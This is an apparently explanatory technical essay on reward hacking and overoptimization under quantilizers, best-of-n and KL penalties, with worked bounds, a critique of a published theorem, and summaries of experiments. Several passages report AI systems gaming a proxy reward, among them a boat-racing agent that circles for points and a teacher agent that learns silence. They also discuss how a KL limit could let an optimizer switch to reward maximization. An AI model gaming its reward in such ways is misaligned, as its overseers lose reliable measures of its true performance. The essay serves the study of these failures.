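The last column of the table comes from a result by Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarizes it: a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has at most 10 times the base policy's expected harm, and one with *q* = 0.01 has at most 100 times. This is because a quantilizer samples only from the top fraction *q* of the base policy, which makes each action there 1/*q* times as likely. At worst, that fraction contains all of the base policy's harm, so the expected harm is multiplied by 1/*q*.

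This upper limit always rises as *q* shrinks, even when actual harm is falling. At *q* = 0.01 in the table, the bound allows a tampering probability of 1, but the actual probability is zero. The bound can't show whether harm rises or falls because it doesn't depend on the ranking. It is the same for any slice holding a fraction *q* of the base policy's probability, whether the slice comes from the top, middle or bottom.

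One commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* proposes sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth, arguing that the proxy and the true goal diverge at the extremes. Another replies that most cases would probably have bad actions in the lower range too. In the table's example, the change would remove all the tampering. If the tampered programs lay between the top 8% and the top 9% instead, both samplers would tamper 10% of the time. Taylor's limit is 10% in all these cases.

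The bound is still useful for the worst case. According to *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post that restates Taylor's theorems, no other strategy can give a better guarantee for the same departure from the base policy. If a strategy makes some action much more likely than the base policy does, all the harm might come from that action. A team that knows nothing about where the harm lies can therefore treat the worst case as monotone in *q*, but it can't assume the same of the harm it measures.

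The bound also requires that costs are never negative. It therefore covers the probability of a harmful event but not a net loss of true reward, which is negative for outputs that are better than average. For example, a base policy might choose equally often between an action that gains 1,000 and one that loses 1,000. Its average loss is zero, so the bound for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 would be twice zero, but that quantilizer could choose the losing action every time. *when to use quantilization* concludes more generally that if the unmeasured part of the reward can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base policy gives any guarantee.

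### A condition that makes harm monotone

Harm is monotone on all three dials if average harm never falls as the proxy reward rises. This condition applies to the average at each score, so some high-scoring outputs may be harmless as long as outputs with the same score are, on average, at least as harmful as those with lower scores.

Loosening a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Raising n in best-of-n sampling multiplies it by a factor that grows as a power of the output's reward percentile. Narrowing a quantilizer multiplies it by zero below the new cutoff and by a constant above it. In each case the factor never falls as the reward rises, so the stronger setting is at least as likely as the weaker one to exceed any given reward, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. If outputs with higher rewards are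 also at least as harmful on average, the stronger setting can't reduce expected harm.

The logic applies to benefits too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats training on human feedback as this kind of exponential reweighting. It shows that this training raises output quality when the learned reward matches true quality, and can amplify the reward's errors when it doesn't.

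The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the four quarters of the base outputs, ordered from highest to lowest score, have harm rates of 8, 2, 4 and 1%. Harm doesn't rise steadily with score, since the third quarter is worse than the second. But a quantilizer's expected harm still rises as *q* falls, from 3.75% at *q* = 1 to 4.7% at *q* = 0.75, 5% at *q* = 0.5 and 8% at *q* = 0.25, because the top quarter is harmful enough to keep the average rising.

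But that result depends on the base policy's proportions. If some higher score is less harmful on average than some lower one, a base policy that produces only those two scores will become less harmful with every increase in optimization. Developers who want harm to be monotone for any base policy therefore need the full condition.

Testers can't establish from proxy scores alone that harm rises with the score. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a "no free lunch" theorem for agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. For any world the agent might be in, there is another with the same observed rewards in which every true reward *R*, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − *R*. The agent can't tell the two apart by observation, and behaviour that does well in one does badly in the other. If designers rule out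 no possibilities in advance, every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The same reversal turns a proxy whose high scores mean harm into one whose high scores mean safety. Testers therefore need separate judgements of harm at each score level.

When harm means a loss of true reward, developers would not want the condition to hold. It would require that average true reward never rise with the proxy reward, so no amount of optimization would help. Developers expect harm in this sense to fall at first, as it did in the programming assistant's best-of-n results. At best, harm then starts to rise and never falls again, so a team can stop at the first confirmed loss of true reward.

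### A theorem about a single turning point

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that would justify this hope. They replace each proxy reward by its percentile among base outputs, from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. Best-of-n then picks percentile *u* with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1 as *n* grows. According to their Theorem 1, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point for a broad class of dials, including best-of-n and, with suitable scores, the KL-penalized policy. The only requirements on the true reward are that it is bounded and non-negative.

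This leaves four regimes, which Khalaf and colleagues identify by whether the true reward is rising or falling at the two ends of the proxy scale:

| Regime | True reward at the lowest proxy scores | True reward at the highest proxy scores | Expected true reward as optimization gets stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rising or flat | Rising or flat | Always rises |
| Reward hacking | Rising | Falling | Rises, then falls |
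| Reward grokking | Falling | Rising | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falling or flat | Falling or flat | Always falls |

In an example of reward hacking from Everitt and colleagues, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. On most routes a higher score meant a better race, but the highest scores came from circling instead of racing. Optimization would therefore favour good racing at moderate strength but circling at high strength.

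A guarantee of at most one turning point would be very useful to a team that raises *n* in steps, because once the true reward began to fall after an initial rise, it could never rise again. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, relies on this guarantee and looks for the one setting where the slope of the expected true reward is zero.

As stated, though, the theorem is false. Suppose an output is harmful if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 60th percentiles or between the 99th and 100th, and harmless otherwise. The lower band might contain plausible mistakes that the proxy scores as average work, and the upper band a rare trick that fools the proxy. Let the true reward be 1 for a harmless output and 0 for a harmful one, which is bounded and non-negative. Best-of-n picks an output between percentiles *a* and *b* with probability *b*ⁿ − *a*ⁿ, which gives:

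| Outputs drawn (*n*) | Harm from the lower band | Harm from the upper band | Total harm | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 11% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 11% | 2% | 13% | 0.87 |
| 7 | 2% | 7% | 9% | 0.91 |
| 20 | less than 0.1% | 18% | 18% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0% | 63% | 63% | 0.37 |

A second draw slightly raises the chance of selecting an output from the lower band, just above the middle. With more draws, the system almost never selects from that band and increasingly selects from the upper one. The expected true reward therefore falls, rises and falls again. Rounding off the bands' sharp edges a little would hardly change the numbers, so the two turning points don't depend on those edges.

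Relying on the theorem here could be dangerous. A team that saw the true reward fall between *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 and recover by *n* = 7 would conclude that its system was in the grokking regime and expect every further increase in *n* to help, but at *n* = 100 the system would do harm 63% of the time.

### Where the proof fails and what repairs it

The mistake is in the appendix. Khalaf and colleagues write the slope of the expected true reward as the average of the true reward multiplied by the score function, which is how fast the logarithm of a probability changes with the dial (it is unrelated to proxy scores). For best-of-n the score function is 1/*n* + ln *u*, which is negative at low percentiles and positive at high ones. Because the true reward is never negative, the product also changes sign only once as *u* rises. They then apply Karlin's theorem that averaging a function over a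 family of distributions like this one can't create additional sign changes as the dial moves. But the theorem requires the same function at every setting, and the product changes with *n* because the score function does.

The conclusion does hold under the stronger assumption that the average true reward, as a function of proxy percentile, has at most one turning point. For best-of-n and a smooth true reward, integration by parts shows that the slope of the expected true reward in *n* is a weighted sum of the true reward's slopes at each percentile, with non-negative weights −*u*ⁿ ln *u*. As *n* grows, these weights shift steadily towards high percentiles. If the true reward first rises with percentile and then falls, raising *n* therefore shifts weight towards the falling part. Once the falling part outweighs the rising part, it continues to do so at every larger *n*, so the expected true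 reward can turn at most once. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a true reward that falls and then rises.

The condition also works for the other two dials. For the KL-penalized policy, the result follows from applying Karlin's theorem to the true reward minus a constant that is the same at every setting. A quantilizer's expected true reward is a running average of true reward from the top rank downwards, and the running average of a curve with one turning point has at most one turning point. In the earlier example with a single band of tampering, harm rose to one peak and then fell, as expected.

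The table of regimes also needs a correction, even when the condition holds. Whether optimization helps or hurts at first depends on the covariance over the whole range of base outputs, not on the slope of the true reward at the lowest proxy scores. Suppose the true reward rises from 0 to 1 over the bottom tenth of percentiles and then falls in a straight line to 0 at the top. Under the table's classification, this is reward hacking and should bring an initial improvement. But optimization hurts from the start, with the expected true reward falling from 0.50 with one draw to 0.37 with two, because the true reward slopes downwards over most of the range.

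Khalaf and colleagues' synthetic experiment couldn't have exposed the gap in the proof, because they designed the true reward to have only one turning point. They set it equal to the proxy reward on most outputs and made it fall as the proxy rose on the highest-scoring ones. Real systems may well have more turning points. One kind of failure concentrated around one score gives harm a single peak, but a second kind at a different score can add another, as in the two-band example. Anyone who relies on a single turning point is assuming that a system's separate failures are placed along the proxy scale so that together they produce only one.

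Testers can check this by sorting base outputs by proxy score and judging the harm at each level. This test is practical for moderate settings but becomes unreliable as optimization gets stronger, because the outputs that determine the result are rare in the base policy. At *n* = 1,000, half of the outputs that best-of-n selects come from the top 0.07% of base outputs, and a sample of 10,000 contains about seven of those.

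## How steeply harm can rise between two settings

To put an upper bound on harm at the next setting, testers need to know *k*, the largest factor by which harm can grow in one step. For the ideal versions of all three dials, they can calculate *k* with simple arithmetic, without knowing which outputs are harmful, as long as every setting starts from the same base policy and harm is never negative.

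### The most that harm can grow in one step

Halving *q* at most doubles expected harm, because at worst the half that the quantilizer keeps contained all the harm. Taylor's bound follows from the same reasoning. In the earlier example of a quantilizer with tampered programs, harm grew at this maximum rate all the way from *q* = 1 to *q* = 0.02.

Doubling *n* also at most doubles expected harm. The best of 2*n* outputs can be found by splitting them into two batches of *n*, taking the best of each, and keeping the better of the two. Each batch's winner has the expected harm of an ordinary best-of-*n* output. The final output is one of these winners, so its harm is at most the sum of theirs, which on average is twice the expected harm at *n*.

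Loosening a KL penalty raises λ, which is 1/β. If λ rises by δ, each output's weight is multiplied by exp(δ*r*), where *r* is its proxy reward. Once the weights are divided by their new total, no output can be more than exp(δ × range) times as likely as before, where the range is the highest proxy reward minus the lowest, so expected harm can't grow by more than that factor. The limit is tighter if harmful outputs score below the maximum or if the average proxy reward before the change, *m*, is already high. Expected harm then grows by a factor of at most exp(δ(*s* − *m*)), where *s* is the highest score of any harmful output.

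With proxy rewards between 0 and 1, raising λ by 0.69 at most doubles harm. But halving β doubles λ, so a team that halves β at every step raises λ by more each time. Going from β = 1 to 0.5 can multiply harm by up to about 2.7, while going from 0.1 to 0.05 can multiply it by up to about 22,000.

These limits apply to the shortfall from the highest possible true reward, if there is one, but like Taylor's bound, they don't cover a net loss of true reward. In the best-of-n example with the programming assistant, the highest true reward was 1 and the average at *n* = 40 was 0.91, a shortfall of 0.09. At *n* = 200 the shortfall could have been at most five times as large, a little under 0.5, and it was actually 0.36.

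### A smooth curve that looks like a jump

Suppose one in a million of the base policy's outputs is harmful and scores 1, and the rest are harmless and score 0. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, shows that under the ideal KL-penalized policy, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities equals their ratio under the base policy times exp(score gap/β). The odds of harm therefore start at one in a million and grow by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit of λ = 1/β. The probability of harm follows an S-shaped logistic curve and reaches 50% at λ = 13.8.

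| β | λ | Probability of harm | Harmful outputs expected in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.0006% | 0.02 |
| 0.28 | 3.6 | 0.004% | 0.1 |
| 0.14 | 7.1 | 0.13% | 4 |
| 0.07 | 14.3 | 62% | 1,850 |
| 0.035 | 28.6 | almost 100% | 3,000 |

The curve is continuous, but halving β from 0.14 to 0.07 multiplies harm by almost 500, which is within the limit of nearly 1,300 for this step. The same increase in harm would take about nine halvings of *q* or nearly ten doublings of *n*. If a team raised λ by 0.69 at a time, harm would at most double at each step, and getting from β = 0.14 to 0.07 would take eleven steps.

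Rarer harm has a later but relatively sharper onset. Going from 10% to 90% always takes 4.4 units of λ, however rare the harmful output is in the base policy. If it is rarer, the whole curve moves to higher values of λ, where 4.4 units are a smaller proportional change:

| Harmful share of base outputs | β at which harm reaches 10% | β at which harm reaches 90% | Reduction in β between them |
|---|---|---|---|
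| 1 in a thousand | 0.21 | 0.11 | 48% |
| 1 in a million | 0.086 | 0.062 | 27% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.054 | 0.044 | 19% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.039 | 0.034 | 15% |

If a team lowers β by a constant percentage at each step, a safer base policy therefore leaves fewer steps between the first visible harm and the point where harm dominates. The example is extreme because no harmless output scores well. If many harmless outputs scored 0.9, they would dominate first, and harmful outputs would then replace them only slowly.

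### What a KL budget allows

John Schulman's proposal on LessWrong would raise a limit on KL divergence instead of lowering β. Suppose an event has probability *p*₀ under the base policy. The cheapest way to raise it to *p* is to scale up all the outputs that cause it by one factor and scale down the rest by another, which costs

*p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀)) nats.

For a one-in-a-million event raised to 50%, this is half of ln 500,000 plus roughly half of ln 0.5, or about 6.2 nats. Smaller budgets also leave a lot of room:

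| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible probability of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 6.2 | 50% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

Making the event rarer helps surprisingly little. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-trillion event to 50% takes 13.1 nats, only about twice as much. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, a forum post about keeping a powerful model close to a weaker, trusted one, also finds that the weaker model's low rate of catastrophe gives little protection, and that the permitted probability of catastrophe grows in proportion to the KL budget. A commenter suggests instead restricting the powerful model to the most likely 98% of the trusted model's actions, which would rule out many rare events.

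KL divergence allows this because it is an average, so a policy can use its whole KL budget to raise the probability of one event. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.002 is also 6.2 nats from its base policy, but it makes no output more than 500 times as likely, so it can raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to at most 0.05%. Similarly, best-of-n makes no output more than *n* times as likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend replacing KL divergence with higher-order Rényi divergences, which penalize large increases in probability more heavily, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*.

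Vaniver worried that even a small KL limit might allow an unsafe policy, because the danger could lie in a small part of the policy. A KL limit would then protect against random changes but not against an optimizer searching for a dangerous one. The arithmetic supports the claim that such policies exist. A programming assistant that solves 10% of its tasks needs a KL limit of at least 1.8 nats to reach 90%, and the same limit would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to about 16%. Whether optimization would find the unsafe policy depends on the proxy reward, since training does not favour harmful outputs that score badly.

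In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that an advanced system probably would find it. They consider a base policy that imitates trusted people by Bayesian prediction, giving some probability to every hypothesis that its data haven't ruled out. One hypothesis is that these people will behave normally until some new kind of event occurs and will then maximize the proxy reward. Until then, the data fit this hypothesis as well as they fit normal behaviour. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the imitator gives it a probability of at least about one in a million, so a policy that always switches diverges from the imitator by at most about 14 nats. This divergence doesn't grow with the time the policy then spends maximizing. More training data hardly helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

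They also tested a language model, Mixtral, as the base policy. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations better than those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and better than those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

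A silent teacher is a mild harm, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to fully show the failure their theory predicts. But the experiment shows that an optimizer can, with little KL divergence, reach behaviour that the people being imitated would hardly ever show. It also shows why the budget should cover the whole output rather than the average token. Even a strict-sounding average of 0.05 nats per token allows almost 13 nats over 256 tokens, and the agent can use most of that in one place.

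### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed error

The limit on a step in λ depends on the range of the proxy reward, and a learned reward model may give a few strange outputs enormous scores. The key property is how quickly scores become rare as they increase. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

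*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy and no gain in true reward. For example, suppose the base policy's proxy reward exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, which gives an average of 1.5. A new policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs can have an average of about 16.5 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead scores above a million in 0.001% of its outputs, the average is the same but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

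Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues call their result catastrophic because the optimization achieves nothing, but such optimization needn't cause a disaster. The second policy in the example changes about one output in 100,000, so it can raise the probability of a harmful event by at most about 1 in 100,000. The average true reward could fall far only if those few outputs were extraordinarily bad.

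Heavy tails also remove the step limit on λ. Outputs with score *s* and combined base probability *p* overtake ordinary ones near λ = ln(1/*p*)/*s*. If scores follow a standard bell curve, those above 5 take over near λ = 3 and those above 10 near λ = 5.3, so higher scores need stronger optimization. With the 1/*x*³ tail, scores above 100 take over near λ = 0.14 and scores above a million near λ = 0.00004, so the most extreme outputs need the least optimization. If scores have no maximum, no β is large enough to prevent this. A real language model has a finite number of possible outputs, so there is a highest score, but it may be too high for the step limit to be useful.

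With light tails, a small KL budget allows only a small gain in average proxy reward. If the error is also independent of the true reward, the average true reward keeps rising as the KL penalty coefficient β falls. An output with true reward *V* and error *X* gets the weight exp(λ*V*) × exp(λ*X*). Because the two factors are independent, the average true reward at each β is the same as if there were no error. This result holds only for tails that fall faster than every exponential, though Kwa and colleagues state it for all light tails. With an exponential tail, the ideal policy no longer exists once λ reaches the tail's rate of decay.

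Independence between the true reward and the proxy's error is a strong assumption. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy reward is exact for very good and very bad outputs but has large errors for mediocre ones. Both the true reward and the errors follow bell curves. The highest proxy rewards nevertheless go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher proxy rewards returns the average true reward to the base policy's level.

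To test whether reward models have light tails in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored only 1.9 points above Llama's average, and Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it in 1% of outputs would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. This suggests light tails for these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests also measured the whole proxy reward, not its error, and Kwa and colleagues expect the error in real reward models to depend on the true reward.

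Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the tails of the proxy rewards heavier by raising the rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. They kept the original signs so that the ranking of outputs stayed the same, then trained a small language model on the transformed rewards. Scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under higher-order Rényi penalties. The transformation would not have affected an ideal quantilizer or best-of-n sampler, because both use only the ranking. Their step limits therefore hold whatever the shape of the tails.

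But true reward can still fall with these two dials. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens when only the top fraction of options by proxy reward is kept, as in a quantilizer. They call Goodhart's law weak if the proxy and true rewards become uncorrelated among the remaining options, and strong if the correlation becomes negative. When true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, the correlation fades very slowly as the fraction shrinks. When true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average true reward rises and then stays level. With a power-law error, which is heavy-tailed like the 1/*x*³ example, the average rises and then falls sharply, back to where it started.

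Even that sharp fall stays within the step limit. If the average true reward peaks at 0.98, the shortfall is 0.02 and needs at least five halvings of *q* to reach 0.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worst case in which the error depends on the true reward but averages zero at every level of it, and the average true reward still falls without limit. The shortfall can at most double with each halving in that case too.

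Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine dependence more generally. If true reward and error are jointly normal and the true reward varies more, the correlation still fades but the true reward keeps rising, which they call the benign form. They also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors go with low true reward. As the minimum proxy reward rises, the average true reward falls towards zero, and it falls faster if the error has a lighter tail. Lighter tails seem less safe here because optimization is measured by the minimum proxy reward. A quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction *q*, would show no difference, because for small *q* the average true reward in this example is about *q* whatever the tail.

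### Why trained policies can escape the limits

The step limits compare two reweightings of one base policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's parameters so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. The ideal KL-penalized policy is the target of many such methods, according to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), but training may not reach it. At β = 0.14, for example, a system might never produce the one-in-a-million harmful output during training. At β = 0.07, it might happen to produce that output, receive a high reward and repeat it until it dominates. The step limits apply only to the ideal policies at these settings, so the trained policies can differ by any factor.

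Cohen and colleagues had this kind of trouble when they first trained their teacher with a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a good enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they made the penalty strong enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They couldn't find a value in between, so they switched to a fixed budget.

Common training methods do limit each update. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong post, explains that small changes in a network's parameters can change its outputs arbitrarily. Trust region policy optimization therefore keeps each new policy within a set KL divergence of the previous one, and PPO discourages large changes in the probability of an action. In a language model, an action is usually one token. If each token could become at most 20% more likely in one update, a 100-token output could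 still become about 80 million times as likely. A commenter on the post suspects that KL penalties mostly keep sentences natural and do little to restrain long-term plans.

Trust region methods also have a mathematical guarantee, which George Washington University's *How can we be sure each policy update makes things better* sets out. The guarantee puts a lower limit on the new policy's reward, based on its distance from the old policy. But it covers only the reward used in training, so if harmful outputs earn a high proxy reward, an update can satisfy the guarantee and still make harm much more common. Zhang and colleagues add that a few extreme proxy rewards can dominate an update and abruptly change a small part of the policy, with little increase in KL divergence.

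The base policy may also change during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that periodically resets the reference policy of the KL penalty. If a team trains to the ideal policy at β = 0.14, makes that policy the new reference and trains again at the same β, the result is the ideal policy for β = 0.07 relative to the original reference. In the logistic example, harm would rise from 0.13% to 62% even though β was set to 0.14 throughout.

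A trained system's behaviour can also depend on the order in which its training settings were applied. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) studied language models with about 7 billion parameters, trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Training at a higher β could reduce a model's abilities, and the loss sometimes persisted after β was lowered. These were losses of ability, not harmful events, but they show that two models trained at the same final β can behave differently. A team therefore can't treat a test of one model as evidence about every model trained at that β.

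Testers can still compare two trained versions. They draw outputs from the new version in isolation and calculate how much likelier each one is than under the old version. The new harm rate is at most *k* times the old one, plus the share of new outputs that have become more than *k* times as likely. This bound is useful only for small changes, because outputs from a version 10 nats away are typically about 22,000 times as likely as before. Alternatively, the team can freeze the trained network, which makes it a fixed base policy, and strengthen optimization only by narrowing *q* or raising *n*. Each halving of *q* or doubling of *n* can then again at most double the harm.

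## What reward-model overoptimization curves show

There is a limit to how fast harm can grow between two ideal policies, but trained systems can exceed it, so experiments are the best guide to how they behave. The most developed experiments measure harm as a loss of true reward. Researchers optimize a language model increasingly strongly for a proxy reward while tracking a better measure of quality. Quality usually rises and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this fall in quality overoptimization.

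### The gold-model experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced these curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

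They express optimization strength as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n they calculate the divergence as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is strictly an upper bound, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). Their largest *n*, 60,000, comes to about 10 nats. The average gain in gold score over the base policy, *R*, fits a simple formula for each method:

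- Best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. Both are fitted constants that differ between methods and proxies. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln *d*, so the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

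With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives this curve:

| Outputs drawn (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain returns to zero at twice the peak distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In this example that is 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. A reinforcement learning curve with α = 1 and β = 0.5 would peak at 7.4 nats and return to zero at about 55 nats.

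### Smooth curves with a turning point

Much of this favours escalation. The curves are smooth and decline slowly after the peak. In the example, doubling *n* from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the gain by only about 0.03. The curves are also predictable. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula with data only up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the scores up to *n* = 60,000.

A team that escalates would want to predict the peak before reaching it, which is harder. Suppose the team in the example has measured the gain only at *n* = 2 and *n* = 10, and each measurement may be off by 0.01. The predicted peak could then lie anywhere from about *n* = 64 to *n* = 550. But the curve is so flat near its top that stopping at either end of this range would give a gain at most about 0.02 below the peak.

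As optimization gets stronger, true reward rises to a peak and then falls, so the loss of true reward isn't monotone. Whether this is a problem for a dose-finding rule depends on what the team counts as unacceptable. If a setting fails only when it scores below the base policy, a pass at *n* = 147 implies a pass at every smaller *n*, because under both formulas the gain stays positive until it falls to zero. If the team requires a gain of at least 0.9, only values of *n* from 17 to about 2,800 pass. A rule that starts at a low *n* and stops at the first failure would then stop immediately, before reaching the settings that work.

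Comparing each setting with the base policy also delays the warning until divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. A team that compares neighbouring settings can notice the decline soon after the peak. Stopping at the first confirmed decline is safe if there is only one peak. Both formulas have a single peak, and Khalaf and colleagues' theorem would guarantee that shape if it held as stated.

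The reinforcement learning formula is least reliable near the base policy, where an escalation begins. Its slope is infinite at *d* = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there. They also advise caution about extrapolating to systems that can actively manipulate the proxy, since these might go through abrupt phase changes that break the trend.

### What moves the peak

An imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily make the gold score peak and then fall. As with the light-tailed errors discussed earlier, independent noise that follows a bell curve slows the rise in gold score but doesn't reverse it. If the gold scores also follow a bell curve, with the same variance as the noise, outputs that score 4 points above the mean on the proxy average 2 points above the mean on the gold model. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to optimization pushing answers outside the range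 of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

Overoptimization is less severe with larger proxies, and the fitted constants change smoothly with proxy size. The two optimized models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one had less to gain. This suggests that a team could locate the peak on a small model before optimizing a large one, but the evidence is limited because it covers only two model sizes.

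In the reinforcement learning runs, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the base policy, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Replacing the proxy during optimization might help more. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to the case where developers train a new proxy on fresh labels at each of *k* equal stages. They assume that the constants stay the same and that the distances *d* add up, as they do in the earlier example of a bell curve shifted repeatedly in one direction. The gain becomes *d*(α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*), which peaks at *k* times the original distance, or *k*² times the original KL divergence. They did not test this, and they expect it to fail once the stages become too short. But it suggests that a team should replace its proxy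 as it increases optimization strength.

### The same hump in other methods

Direct preference optimization and similar methods also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods at seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the results against summaries from the dataset. As the penalty weakened, win rates generally rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

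The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the methods. With weak penalties, many runs did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. A team that tested only the finished model at each penalty would miss those peaks, because the amount of optimization depends on training time as well as the penalty.

Developers can also change best-of-n so that performance no longer peaks and then falls as *n* grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers, and its results keep improving with larger *n*. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for a method whose ideal form is a quantilizer, which samples from the base policy's outputs above a proxy-reward threshold. If the threshold is fixed, drawing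 more samples presumably brings the system closer to the same quantilizer without making it optimize harder, so a test of optimization strength needs to vary the threshold.

### How much optimization the data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law for how much. Under this law, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of *K* and ln *M*, where *K* is the KL budget and *M* is the number of comparisons.

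The law comes from a model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve. The best of *m* draws lies about √(2 ln *m*) standard deviations above the average. A policy with a budget of *K* nats can, in effect, pick the best of about e^*K* answers. But *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, and only some fraction *p* of these are relevant to a given prompt. Increasing the budget stops helping once the policy can choose among more answers than can be ranked from the data. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting *K* in proportion to ln(*pM*), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

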